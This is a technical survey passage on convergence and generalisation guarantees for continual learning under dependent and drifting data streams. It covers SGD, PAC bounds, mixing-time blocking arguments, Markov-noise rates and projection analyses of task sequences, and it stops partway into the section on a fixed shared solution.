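# Convergence and generalisation in continual learning when data are not i.i.d. and the target moves

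## Learning from a stream of data: the setting and the terms

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as machine learning that works incrementally on a non-stationary stream of data. A stream is data that arrive over time, and "non-stationary" means that their distribution changes. "Incrementally" means that new learning should add to earlier knowledge without overwriting it. Examples include a spam filter and a language model that its developer updates every few months.

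Most theorems about machine learning cover a simpler case, where the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example comes from the same distribution and is unaffected by the others. In this case, we can use convergence theorems to work out how quickly training approaches the best parameters, and generalisation theorems to work out how far performance on the training data carries over to new data.

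### A model, its loss and stochastic gradient descent

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. An example $z$ is usually an input $x$ together with the correct output $y$. The loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how badly the model does on that example, for instance by the squared difference between its output and $y$. If examples come from a distribution $P$, the expected loss is the average over everything $P$ can produce:

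$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell(\theta, z)].$$

Since $P$ is unknown, we cannot compute $F$ directly. We can instead compute the empirical loss $\hat F_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta, z_i)$, the average loss over the $n$ examples in hand.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss one example at a time:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t).$$

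The gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction in which the loss on the current example rises fastest. SGD steps in the opposite direction, and the step size $\gamma_t$ (the "learning rate") sets how far. With i.i.d. data, the gradient on one example equals the gradient of $F$ plus noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, traces the method to a root-finding algorithm of Robbins and Monro from the early 1950s and distinguishes two ways of running it. SGD moves towards the minimiser of the expected loss if each step uses a fresh example, and towards the minimiser of the empirical loss if each step uses an example drawn at random from a stored data set.

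### Convexity, strong convexity and smoothness

How fast SGD gets there depends on the curvature of the loss. Take a model with one parameter and the loss

$$F(\theta) = \frac{a}{2}(\theta - m)^2,$$

a parabola with its lowest point at $m$ and curvature (second derivative) $a$. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, which for the parabola means $a \ge 0$. Strong convexity asks for more: the curvature must be at least some $\mu > 0$ everywhere. The loss then has exactly one minimiser and rises at least as fast as $\frac{\mu}{2}$ times the squared distance from it. Smoothness is the opposite limit, a curvature of at most $L$, which stops the gradient from changing abruptly.

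Both numbers are bounds and need not be tight. Weissmann plots $f(x) = x^2$, which has curvature 2, as an example that satisfies the definitions with $\mu = 1$ and $L = 10$. The ratio $\kappa = L/\mu$, called the condition number, matters when there are several parameters. For $F(\theta) = \frac12(\theta_1^2 + 100\,\theta_2^2)$, the tightest bounds are $\mu = 1$ and $L = 100$, so $\kappa = 100$. Gradient descent with step size 1/100 removes all the error in the steep direction, $\theta_2$, in one step, but only 1% per step in the flat direction, $\theta_1$.

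The parabola also shows what noise does. With exact gradients, each step multiplies the distance to $m$ by $1 - \gamma a$, so with $a = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ the error shrinks by a tenth every time. With noisy gradients, the expected squared distance $E_t$ follows

$$E_{t+1} = (1 - \gamma a)^2 E_t + \gamma^2 \sigma^2,$$

and settles at $\gamma\sigma^2 / (a(2 - \gamma a))$ instead of zero. For $a = \sigma^2 = 1$ that level is about 0.053 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and about 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.01$, where the approach takes roughly ten times as long. A constant step size therefore leaves SGD hovering around the minimiser. To converge fully, the step size has to shrink, and a learner with a tiny step size is slow to react if $m$ later moves.

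### What the standard guarantees state

For a strongly convex and smooth expected loss, i.i.d. examples and a step size that falls in proportion to $1/t$, Weissmann proves that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{C}{t + s},$$

where $\theta^*$ is the minimiser, $s$ is a constant proportional to $\kappa$, and $C$ depends on the starting distance, the noise and the curvature. Halving the squared error thus takes about twice as many steps. Weaker assumptions give weaker results. If the loss is convex but not strongly so, the excess loss of a weighted average of the iterates falls at the slower rate $\log t/\sqrt{t}$. Without convexity, which is the case for neural networks, that rate applies only to the smallest expected squared gradient seen so far, and a small gradient need not mean a small loss. The strongly convex bound presupposes one function $F$ and one point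 $\theta^*$ that stay put for the whole run.

The standard guarantee for generalisation comes from the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner chooses a predictor $\hat h$ from a class $\mathcal{H}$. As *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) sets out, it has to come within an error $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the training data. If some predictor in the class is perfect, the error is simply the expected loss. Otherwise the comparison is with the best predictor in the class:

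$$F(\hat h) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} F(h) + \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta.$$

For binary classification, a sample of order $(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta})/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (2025) cites this result as the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines that divide a plane. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the data needed, whereas dividing $\delta$ by ten adds only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the numerator. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a class of binary classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

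Textbooks call this guarantee "distribution-free" because it holds for any $P$, but the training and future examples must come from the same $P$.

### Streams, tasks and drift

In continual learning, the data distribution depends on time. The example $z_t$ comes from $P_t$, the expected loss at time $t$ is $F_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_t}[\ell(\theta, z)]$, and its minimiser is $\theta^*_t$. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) write in *To Retain or to Adapt?* that a system under such drift has to maintain performance "relative to a moving target".

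Researchers usually simplify the stream by dividing it into tasks, stretches during which $P_t$ stays fixed. Split MNIST, a common test, divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The distribution then jumps at each boundary, and many methods rely on being told when. Van de Ven and colleagues also describe a task-free setting that allows gradual change. With $Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$ for the distributions of the underlying tasks,

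$$P_t = \sum_k \pi_k(t)\, Q_k,$$

where the weights $\pi_k(t)$ sum to one. A sharp boundary is the special case in which one weight drops from one to zero as another rises from zero to one. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, add incremental drift, which passes through intermediate stages, and recurring drift, in which an old distribution comes back.

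Researchers partly decide where a task begins. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, trained a small "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network whose weights moved along a smooth path. They divided the same path into more or fewer tasks, using the same amount of computation each time. With more tasks, the student did worse on the parts of the path least like the final task and better on the parts most like it. A bound that depends on the number of tasks therefore depends partly on how the researcher divides the stream.

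The problem is hard because the learner has limited access to past data. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as keeping the summed expected loss over all tasks so far low, although the earlier data are unavailable or available only in restricted form. A common compromise is replay, in which the learner trains on stored past examples together with new ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) models the storage as a budget of $M$ examples shared equally among $T$ tasks. With $M = 1000$, going from ten tasks to a hundred cuts each task's share from 100 examples to ten, which increases the typical error in estimating an old task's loss by a factor of about three ($\sqrt{10}$). Streaming systems are often restricted further, to a single pass over the data.

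A neural network trained on one task after another tends to lose the earlier ones quickly and drastically, which is called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) showed that the effects of many small parameter changes on old tasks do not mostly cancel out, contrary to what Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986. Van de Ven and colleagues stress that a network that forgets one task after training on another can learn both when their examples are interleaved, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting in that case.

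Language models behave the same way. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two million parameters on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting them and adding modulo 1000. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When the researchers mixed in practice examples that the model had generated before each new task, the forgetting disappeared. Capacity does set a limit in other cases. A six-million-parameter model that they trained on 100 billion tokens of text could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English.

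### Three meanings of "non-i.i.d."

"Non-i.i.d. data" can refer to three different properties of a stream, and a theorem that covers one may not help with another.

**Dependence between examples.** Suppose a sensor repeats its last reading with probability 0.99 and otherwise takes a fresh one from a fixed distribution $P$. Every reading has distribution $P$, and the best parameters never change, but a thousand readings contain only about eleven independent ones. The mixing time is on the order of a hundred steps, which is roughly how far apart two examples must be before they are nearly independent.

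**Change of distribution.** Here $P_t$ varies with $t$, even if each example is independent of the rest.

**Change of the best answer.** Here $\theta^*_t$ moves. If the loss function is fixed, this requires a change in the distribution $P_t$, because $P_t$ determines $F_t$. But $P_t$ can change without moving $\theta^*_t$, as a small regression shows.

Let the model predict $\theta x$ with loss $\frac12(\theta x - y)^2$, and let the data follow $y = bx + \text{noise}$, where the noise averages to zero independently of $x$ and has constant variance. The expected loss is then $\frac12\mathbb{E}[x^2](\theta - b)^2$ plus a constant. This is the parabola from before, with curvature $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ and minimiser $b$. Now keep a model fixed at $\theta = 2.5$ and vary the data:

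| Data | Curvature | Best answer | Excess loss at $\theta = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 2$, inputs $\pm 1$ | 1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| $b = 2$, inputs $\pm 3$ | 9 | 2 | 1.125 |
| $b = 3$, inputs $\pm 1$ | 1 | 3 | 0.125 |

From the first row to the second, the inputs spread out and the fixed model's excess loss rises ninefold, but the best answer stays the same. From the first row to the third, the best answer moves by one unit, but the fixed model's loss does not change. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* that a fixed model's error can change while the optimal model does not, and vice versa. The error is therefore an unreliable sign of whether the target has moved.

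Researchers call a change in the inputs alone virtual drift, and a change in the relation between inputs and outputs real drift. Virtual drift can move the best answer unless the model class is rich enough. Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$ and the model is still the straight line $\theta x$. The best slope is $\mathbb{E}[x^3]/\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, which is 1.8 when $x$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability and 3.64 when $x$ is 3 or 4, so the best line changes even though the relation stays the same. Hinder and colleagues prove that virtual drift can have this effect in linear regression, though not for decision trees or nearest-neighbour methods.

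Theorists of continual learning often relax only part of the i.i.d. assumption. In *Global Convergence of Continual Learning on Non-IID Data*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier theory let the distribution change between tasks but kept the data i.i.d. within each task. They also note that much of this theory assumed a single minimiser common to all tasks. The distribution then changes, but the same answer remains best for every task, as in the first two rows of the table.

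### Notation

Theorems about changing data share a small vocabulary.

| Symbol or term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $P_t$, $F_t$, $\theta^*_t$ | Distribution, expected loss and minimiser (the target) at time $t$ |
| $\gamma$, $\sigma^2$ | Step size; variance of the gradient noise |
| $\mu$, $L$, $\kappa = L/\mu$ | Lower and upper bounds on curvature; condition number |
| $\Delta$ | Distance that the minimiser moves per step |
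| $D$ | Change in the data distribution per step, in whatever measure a theorem specifies |
| Tracking error | $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_t - \theta^*_t\rVert^2$ |
| Static regret | Cumulative excess loss over the best single answer |
| Dynamic regret | Cumulative excess loss over a sequence of answers that may change each step |
| Generalisation gap | Difference between the loss on the training data and the expected loss on new data |
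| Forgetting | Rise in loss on earlier tasks after later ones; some authors, Zhu and colleagues among them, mean the average loss on past tasks |

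## Which steps of the standard proofs need i.i.d. data

The usual proofs that SGD converges and that a PAC learner generalises use the i.i.d. assumption at several steps. Dependence between examples undermines some of these steps, and a changing distribution undermines others.

### The SGD recursion

Write $g_t = \nabla\ell(\theta_t, z_t)$ for the gradient on the current example and keep the step size $\gamma$ constant. Subtracting $\theta^*$ from both sides of the SGD update and squaring gives

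$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\rVert^2 = \lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2 - 2\gamma\,\langle g_t,\ \theta_t-\theta^*\rangle + \gamma^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2 .$$

This is plain algebra and holds for any data. The assumptions enter with the middle term, which has to pull the parameters towards $\theta^*$ on average. The current parameters $\theta_t$ depend on all the earlier examples. If $z_t$ is a fresh draw from $P$, independent of those examples, then

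$$\mathbb{E}[g_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}] = \nabla F(\theta_t),$$

and the gradient is **unbiased given the past**. It is not enough for the gradient to be right on average over all possible histories. It has to be right on average for the history that produced this particular $\theta_t$.

Strong convexity now gives $\langle\nabla F(\theta_t), \theta_t-\theta^*\rangle \ge \mu\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2$, because the gradient of $F$ vanishes at $\theta^*$. Smoothness and the noise variance bound the last term by $\gamma^2(L^2\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2+\sigma^2)$. With $E_t$ for the expected squared distance and $\gamma \le \mu/L^2$, the result is

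$$E_{t+1} \le (1-\gamma\mu)\,E_t + \gamma^2\sigma^2, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad E_t \le (1-\gamma\mu)^t E_0 + \frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

Going from the one-step inequality to the bound after $t$ steps uses two further premises, that **the loss is the same at every step** and that **the minimiser is fixed**. The loss can change without affecting the recursion for the distance if every $F_t$ has the same minimiser and satisfies the same bounds $\mu$ and $L$, but the step size must suit the loss with the largest curvature. In the earlier regression example, spreading the inputs from $\pm1$ to $\pm3$ raised the curvature from 1 to 9 and left the best answer at 2. With a step size of 0.25, each step multiplies the expected error by 0.75 before the change and by $1-0.25\cdot 9=-1.25$ after it, so SGD diverges even though the minimiser has not moved.

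A moving minimiser is a bigger problem for the proof. The left side of the inequality then measures the distance to $\theta^*_t$, but the next step starts from the distance to $\theta^*_{t+1}$, which can be larger by as much as $\Delta$. If the step size keeps shrinking, the learner eventually cannot make up that extra distance.

### The steps of a PAC bound

The simplest PAC proof takes a finite class $\mathcal H$ and a loss between 0 and 1. For a single predictor $h$ and $n$ independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average loss strays from its mean:

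$$\Pr\big(|\hat F_n(h)-F(h)|>\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)\le 2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Adding up these chances over the whole class shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor's empirical loss is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its expected loss once $n\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$. For a thousand predictors, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 2,100 examples. (For infinite classes, the VC dimension plays the part of $\ln|\mathcal H|$.) If $\hat h$ has the lowest empirical loss and $h^*$ the lowest expected loss, then

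$$F(\hat h)\le\hat F_n(\hat h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le\hat F_n(h^*)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le F(h^*)+\varepsilon .$$

Independence gives concentration, meaning that the average loss is close to its own mean. That mean equals the future loss because past and future examples are assumed to share one distribution. The comparison with $h^*$ is useful only if the same hypothesis remains best for all future data.

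### Cases that break the premises

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$, and the data are 1,000 flips of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1. The best $\theta$ is 0.5. If we shuffle the flips, they remain an i.i.d. sample, and SGD with step size 0.1 ends near 0.5, give or take about 0.11. If we sort them, so that roughly 500 zeros come before 500 ones, SGD ends at 1 to more than twenty decimal places. The empirical loss is the same function in either order, so a learner that minimises it directly gets the same answer both times. Sorting breaks only the condition that the gradient is unbiased given the past.

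We can also describe the sorted stream as two tasks, one with target 0 and the other with target 1. Each gradient is then unbiased for the current task's loss, SGD has followed its target, and the premise that fails is that the minimiser is fixed. Whether the final answer of 1 counts as a success depends on whether we test the learner on the current class or on both.

Drift breaks the PAC proof at a different point. The average still concentrates, but around the mean of the past examples, which differs from the mean of the next one. Suppose the examples are independent with variance 1, and their mean starts at 0 and rises by 0.001 per step. After 1,000 examples, the average has a standard error of 0.03 and lies near 0.5, but the next example has mean 1. After 4,000 examples, the standard error has halved, but the average lies near 2 and the next example has mean 4, so more data has increased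 the error. Generalisation bounds for drifting data therefore carry an extra term for the change in distribution. The best answer also moves in this example, but a change in distribution can raise the loss without moving it. In the earlier regression, wider inputs raised a fixed model's excess loss ninefold and left the best answer unchanged.

*Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that isolates the problem with comparing against a fixed best hypothesis. The outcomes are independent, and each is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times. Averages concentrate, and any fixed predictor has the same average loss in the future as in the past. The PAC guarantee therefore holds, but it is useless because the best fixed predictor is wrong half the time. A predictor that predicts 0 at odd times and 1 at even times is wrong only 20% of the time.

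The remaining case is a stationary Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one and every state has the same distribution $P$ when we ignore the history. The expected loss and its minimiser never change, and sample averages converge to their expectations under $P$. But the next example, given the last one, does not have distribution $P$, so the gradient is biased given the past and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The theory for this case, dependence without drift, is close to complete.

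### What a dependent example is worth

Take a chain with two states, $+1$ and $-1$, that switches with probability 0.01 at each step. In the long run it spends half its time in each state, so its mean is zero and its variance is one. Two readings $k$ steps apart have correlation $(1-2\cdot0.01)^k=0.98^k$. The variance of an average of $n$ readings adds up all these correlations:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n z_t\Big)\approx\frac1n\Big(1+2\sum_{k\ge1}0.98^k\Big)=\frac1n\Big(1+\frac{2\cdot0.98}{0.02}\Big)=\frac{99}{n}.$$

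With 10,000 readings, the standard error of the mean is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 if the readings were independent. The 10,000 readings estimate the mean about as precisely as 100 independent readings would, so their effective sample size is about 100.

The sensor in the previous section, which mostly repeats its last reading, makes about eleven fresh draws in a thousand readings. Its effective sample size is even smaller, about six, because draws that last longer get more weight.

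### Mixing and the blocking argument

A generalisation bound has to control many averages at once, and their correlations may all differ, so it requires a measure of dependence that covers every function of the data. The usual choice is the mixing coefficient $\beta(k)$. It compares two distributions for the part of the stream that starts $k$ steps ahead, one given everything up to now and one without that knowledge. The coefficient is the total variation distance between them (the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event), averaged over possible pasts. A stricter version, $\varphi$-mixing, uses the worst past. For the two-state chain, $\beta(k)=\frac12\cdot0.98^k$, which falls below 1/4, a common cut-off for the mixing time, after 35 steps and below 1/10,000 after 422.

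The blocking argument turns a small $\beta$ into a usable bound. *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (2008) traces the idea to Bernstein in 1927, but its standard form comes from Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*. It runs as follows:

1. Cut the stream into consecutive blocks of length $b$ and set every other block aside, so that a gap of $b$ steps separates the blocks that remain.
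2. Replace the remaining blocks with independent ones that have the same internal distribution. If there are $m$ of them, this changes the probability of any event by at most $(m-1)\,\beta(b)$.
3. Apply the classical theory to the independent blocks, treating each block as one observation.
4. Do the same for the blocks set aside, and combine the two results.

Yu used this to prove that empirical averages converge uniformly over VC classes. If the mixing coefficients fall slightly faster than $1/n$, the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the same order as for independent data. Mohri and Rostamizadeh later replaced the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the sample (*Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*). This often gives tighter bounds.

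Blocking greatly reduces the effective sample size. In *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, Poudel (2026) calculates the block length explicitly for two-state chains, choosing $b$ so that $\beta(b)\le1/n$. With a switching probability of 0.01 and $n=10{,}000$, the formula gives only 20 blocks of 496 steps each. The variance calculation gave about 100 independent readings for the same data. Part of the difference arises because the variance calculation covers only one average, while the blocks are nearly independent for every function of the data. The rest is usable information that the argument discards by treating each block of 496 readings as no more informative than a single reading.

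These bounds also cover only the loss on a new example drawn from the stationary distribution. The next example in the stream may be much easier to predict. In the two-state chain, every fixed prediction is wrong half the time, but predicting that the last state will repeat is wrong only 1% of the time.

### SGD on a dependent stream

For the loss $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$, SGD with step size $1/t$ computes the running average of the data, so its squared error on the two-state chain is $99/t$ instead of $1/t$. Sarkar, Chakrabartty and Aggarwal (2026) proved in *High-Probability PL-SGD with Markovian Noise* that, on the same kind of chain and loss, other step sizes proportional to $1/t$ also give an excess loss of at least order $\sigma^2\tau/t$ after $t$ steps, where $\tau$ is the mixing time.

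With a constant step size, dependence raises the level at which SGD hovers. For curvature 1 and noise variance 1, the expected squared distance from the minimiser settles at these values:

| Step size | Independent noise | Two-state chain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.84 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.33 | 66 |
| 0.001 | 0.00050 | 0.047 | 94 |

SGD with step size $\gamma$ effectively averages over roughly the last $1/\gamma$ examples. At $\gamma=0.1$ that is ten examples, while the chain typically stays in one state for a hundred, so the parameter follows the current state. At $\gamma=0.001$ the average covers about ten such runs, and the inflation approaches the full factor of 99. The target is fixed at zero, but the large-step learner behaves exactly as it would if the target were moving, because a sticky stream and a drifting one look the same over a short window.

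We can repair the convergence proof by evaluating the current example's gradient at the parameters from $m$ steps earlier, $\theta_{t-m}$. These parameters depend only on data up to time $t-m$, and the current example is nearly independent of those data, so the gradient is nearly unbiased given the past up to $t-m$. Replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_{t-m}$ changes the parameters by at most $m\gamma G$ if no gradient is longer than $G$. The recursion multiplies the gradient by $2\gamma$, so the replacement adds a term of order $\gamma^2m$ to the existing $\gamma^2\sigma^2$ term. With $m$ close to the mixing time $\tau$, the final error grows by a factor of about $\tau$, in line with the small-step rows of the table.

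Sarkar and colleagues refined this argument to get an upper bound of order $\tau/t$, up to logarithms, that holds with high probability for all steps at once. The best earlier bound of that kind for plain SGD grew with $\tau^2$. Instead of strong convexity, their result needs only the weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $\lVert\nabla F(\theta)\rVert^2\ge2\mu(F(\theta)-\min F)$, which holds for some non-convex losses. However, the learner's parameters must not influence which data the chain produces next.

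For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the main result is older. Duchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2011), in *Ergodic Mirror Descent*, analysed SGD and a generalisation of it without changing the algorithm to allow for dependence. If the gradients are at most $G$ long and the parameters stay in a region of radius $R$, the excess loss of the averaged parameters after $T$ steps is of order

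$$RG\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{T}},$$

compared with $RG/\sqrt T$ for independent data. A mixing time of 100 thus makes the error ten times larger, or makes the same accuracy take a hundred times as many steps. The process need not be Markov, as long as its distribution given the past approaches a stationary one at a uniform rate. The best step size is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt\tau$, and misjudging it by a factor of $c$ increases the bound by at most about $c$. Duchi and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound: no method that relies on $T$ such gradients can do better in the worst case, apart from constants.

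Dependence slows the start of training too. *First Order Methods with Markovian Noise* (2023) gives a lower bound of order $\tau\sqrt{L/\mu}\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$ on the steps that any gradient method needs to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, not counting the additional steps that noise requires. A learner cannot correct an error in some direction until it sees data that the error affects, and a slow chain may take a long time to produce such data. A chain that does not start in its stationary distribution adds a further bias. A theorem on non-convex training in *Streaming Federated Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) includes this bias as a separate term, proportional to the average distance between the chain's distribution and the stationary one.

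### Noise that is unpredictable given the past

The worst cases above have something in common: the noise itself is predictable. If the last gradient was too high, the next one probably will be too. Suppose instead that the noise $w_t$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[w_t\mid\text{everything before } w_t]=0 .$$

Such a sequence is called a martingale difference. It need not be independent. The size of the noise may depend on earlier shocks, for example, as long as its average given the past remains zero. Now let $a_t$ be a weight that depends only on what came before $w_t$. For $s<t$,

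$$\mathbb{E}[a_sw_s\,a_tw_t]=\mathbb{E}\big[a_sw_sa_t\,\mathbb{E}[w_t\mid\text{past}]\big]=0,$$

so all the cross terms vanish, and the variance of $\sum_t a_tw_t$ is the sum of the individual variances, just as for independent noise. There is a matching concentration result, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, for bounded martingale differences. The SGD recursion itself never used full independence. It used the conditional mean of the gradient, and the gradient error there only has to be a martingale difference.

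A regression example shows how much this can matter. The input $x$ is 1 or 2 and follows a chain that switches between them with probability 0.01 at each step, and we fit a line $\theta x$ to 10,000 examples by least squares.

Suppose first that $y=2x+w$, where $w$ is fresh noise of variance 1. The error in the fitted slope is $\sum x_tw_t/\sum x_t^2$, which has a standard error of about 0.0063. Independent inputs would give the same figure, because each measurement has fresh noise even when the chain stays at $x=1$ for a long time.

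Now suppose that $y=x^2$ exactly. The best slope is 1.8, as computed earlier. At that slope the gradient is $+0.8$ when $x=1$ and $-0.8$ when $x=2$, so it is the same two-state chain as before, scaled by 0.8. The standard error of the fitted slope rises tenfold, from 0.0032 for independent inputs to 0.032. The labels have no noise, but the model is wrong in a way that makes its errors depend on the input, so the errors are as correlated over time as the inputs are.

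In *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020) showed that this distinction determines what any algorithm can achieve in $d$-dimensional linear regression on data from a Markov chain. In what they call the agnostic setting, the errors of the best linear model may depend on the input. The excess loss due to noise is then at least of order $\tau\sigma^2d/T$, which is worse than for independent data by a factor of the mixing time $\tau$. Their proof constructs two chains that have different best parameters but very probably produce identical data up to time $T$, so no algorithm can reliably distinguish them. *Minimax Optimality and Spectral Routing for Majority-Vote Ensembles under Markov Dependence* (2026) adapts this argument to classification error. If the noise is independent of the input, the achievable rate is $\sigma^2d/T$, which does not depend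 on the mixing time, and mixing affects only how fast the learner's initial error shrinks.

In the agnostic setting, the crude method of using about one example in every $\tau$ and discarding the rest is optimal up to logarithms. Ordinary SGD with a constant step size can be worse, because it may converge to the wrong answer. In the regression on $y=x^2$, the slope drifts towards the value that fits the current input perfectly, which is 1 while the chain stays at $x=1$ and 2 while it stays at $x=2$. The long-run average of the slope is 1.53 with step size 0.1 and 1.67 with step size 0.01, and averaging over more steps does not bring it to the correct value of 1.8. With independent inputs, the average would be 1.8 at either step size.

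Even with independent noise, Bresler and colleagues found a chain on which constant-step SGD does worse by a factor of $\tau$. If the chain stays near one input for a long time, SGD keeps correcting its estimate along the same direction, and each correction partly overwrites the one before. When the chain moves on, the estimate along that direction stays where the last few noisy examples left it. A parallel version of SGD avoids this problem. For one process, in which each input is a slightly perturbed copy of the last, they also showed that replaying stored examples in random order reduces the factor from $\tau$ to $\sqrt\tau$. Replay helps here by breaking up correlations in a stream whose distribution is fixed, so some of its benefit in practice may come from something other than preventing forgetting.

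### When mixing costs only a burn-in

Can we avoid the loss of sample size beyond linear models? Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, proved that we can for least-squares regression over general function classes. They assume that $y_t=f_\star(x_t)+w_t$, where the true function $f_\star$ belongs to the class (the problem is "realisable") and the noise is a martingale difference. They also need a condition on the inputs, which they call trajectory hypercontractivity. For every function $f$ that is the difference between a candidate and the truth,

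$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t\lVert f(x_t)\rVert^4\Big]\le C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t\lVert f(x_t)\rVert^2\Big]\Big)^{\alpha}\qquad\text{with }\alpha>1 .$$

The condition rules out candidates that agree with the truth almost everywhere but differ greatly on a few rare inputs, since a slow process might not visit those inputs for a long time. It holds for any function class if the inputs come from a finite-state chain that can reach every state and does not cycle periodically.

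The proof splits the error into two parts. The noise term is the same as for independent data, because the cross terms vanish. Dependence between inputs matters only for showing that a function far from the truth is also far from it on the sample. This step needs only a one-sided bound, which is much easier to prove than full concentration. With $\alpha=2$, the probability of failure is at most of order $N\exp\!\big(-T/(8C\lVert\Gamma\rVert^2)\big)$, where $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the class and $\lVert\Gamma\rVert$ measures dependence across the whole stream. Once $T$ is large enough, this probability is negligible and the error matches the i.i.d. rate up to constants, so mixing affects only the length of this burn-in period.

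The guaranteed burn-in can be very long. For the two-state chain, $C=2$ and $\lVert\Gamma\rVert^2$ is about 9,900, so the exponential takes about 160,000 steps to shrink by a factor of $e$. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the 10,000 examples in the regression above, even though the direct calculation shows no loss.

Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, dropped the requirement that the true function belong to the class, provided the class is convex and satisfies a similar condition on rare inputs. They returned to blocking but replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which depends mainly on the variance of a block's sum rather than its largest possible value. For a block of 100 independent readings of $\pm1$, the largest possible squared sum is 10,000, but the variance of the sum is only 100. A proof using Hoeffding's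 inequality therefore loses a factor of 100 even when the data are independent. With Bernstein's inequality, the block length appears only in a term that shrinks faster than the main one.

This does not contradict the lower bound of Bresler and colleagues, because the main term in the new bound contains the variance of the summed noise, including correlations. That variance includes the full factor of 99 for the line fitted to $y=x^2$, but there is no such factor when a wrong model's errors are uncorrelated over time. After the burn-in, the relevant correlation is therefore that of the model's errors, which can be much weaker than that of the data.

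Ziemann and Tu's theorem also allows non-stationary inputs, provided that the test data follow the same sequence of distributions and $f_\star$ remains correct throughout. Work on sequences of tasks often makes a similar assumption. For instance, *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) lets the inputs of each task depend on those of earlier tasks but assumes one true predictor for all tasks.

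## Converging to one fixed solution across a sequence of tasks

When one predictor is right for every task, the target stays fixed even though the data change from task to task, so a learner can converge in the ordinary sense. Convergence is difficult because the learner trains on only one task at a time, and each task only partly determines the predictor.

### Training to convergence is a projection

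Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed the simplest version of this problem. Task $m$ consists of inputs, the rows of a matrix $X_m$, and outputs $y_m$. The model is linear and has more parameters than any task has independent examples, so infinitely many parameter vectors fit each task perfectly. These vectors form a flat set $S_m = \{\theta : X_m\theta = y_m\}$, such as a line or a plane. The key assumption is that some point $\theta^*$ lies in every $S_m$, which makes it a shared minimiser with zero loss on all tasks.

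The learner trains on a task until the loss reaches zero, then moves on and keeps nothing but its parameters. Gradient descent on the squared loss moves the parameters only along directions that occur in the task's inputs, so it stops at the point of $S_m$ nearest to where it started. Training on a task therefore projects the parameters onto that task's solution set:

$$\theta_t - \theta^* = P_m(\theta_{t-1} - \theta^*).$$

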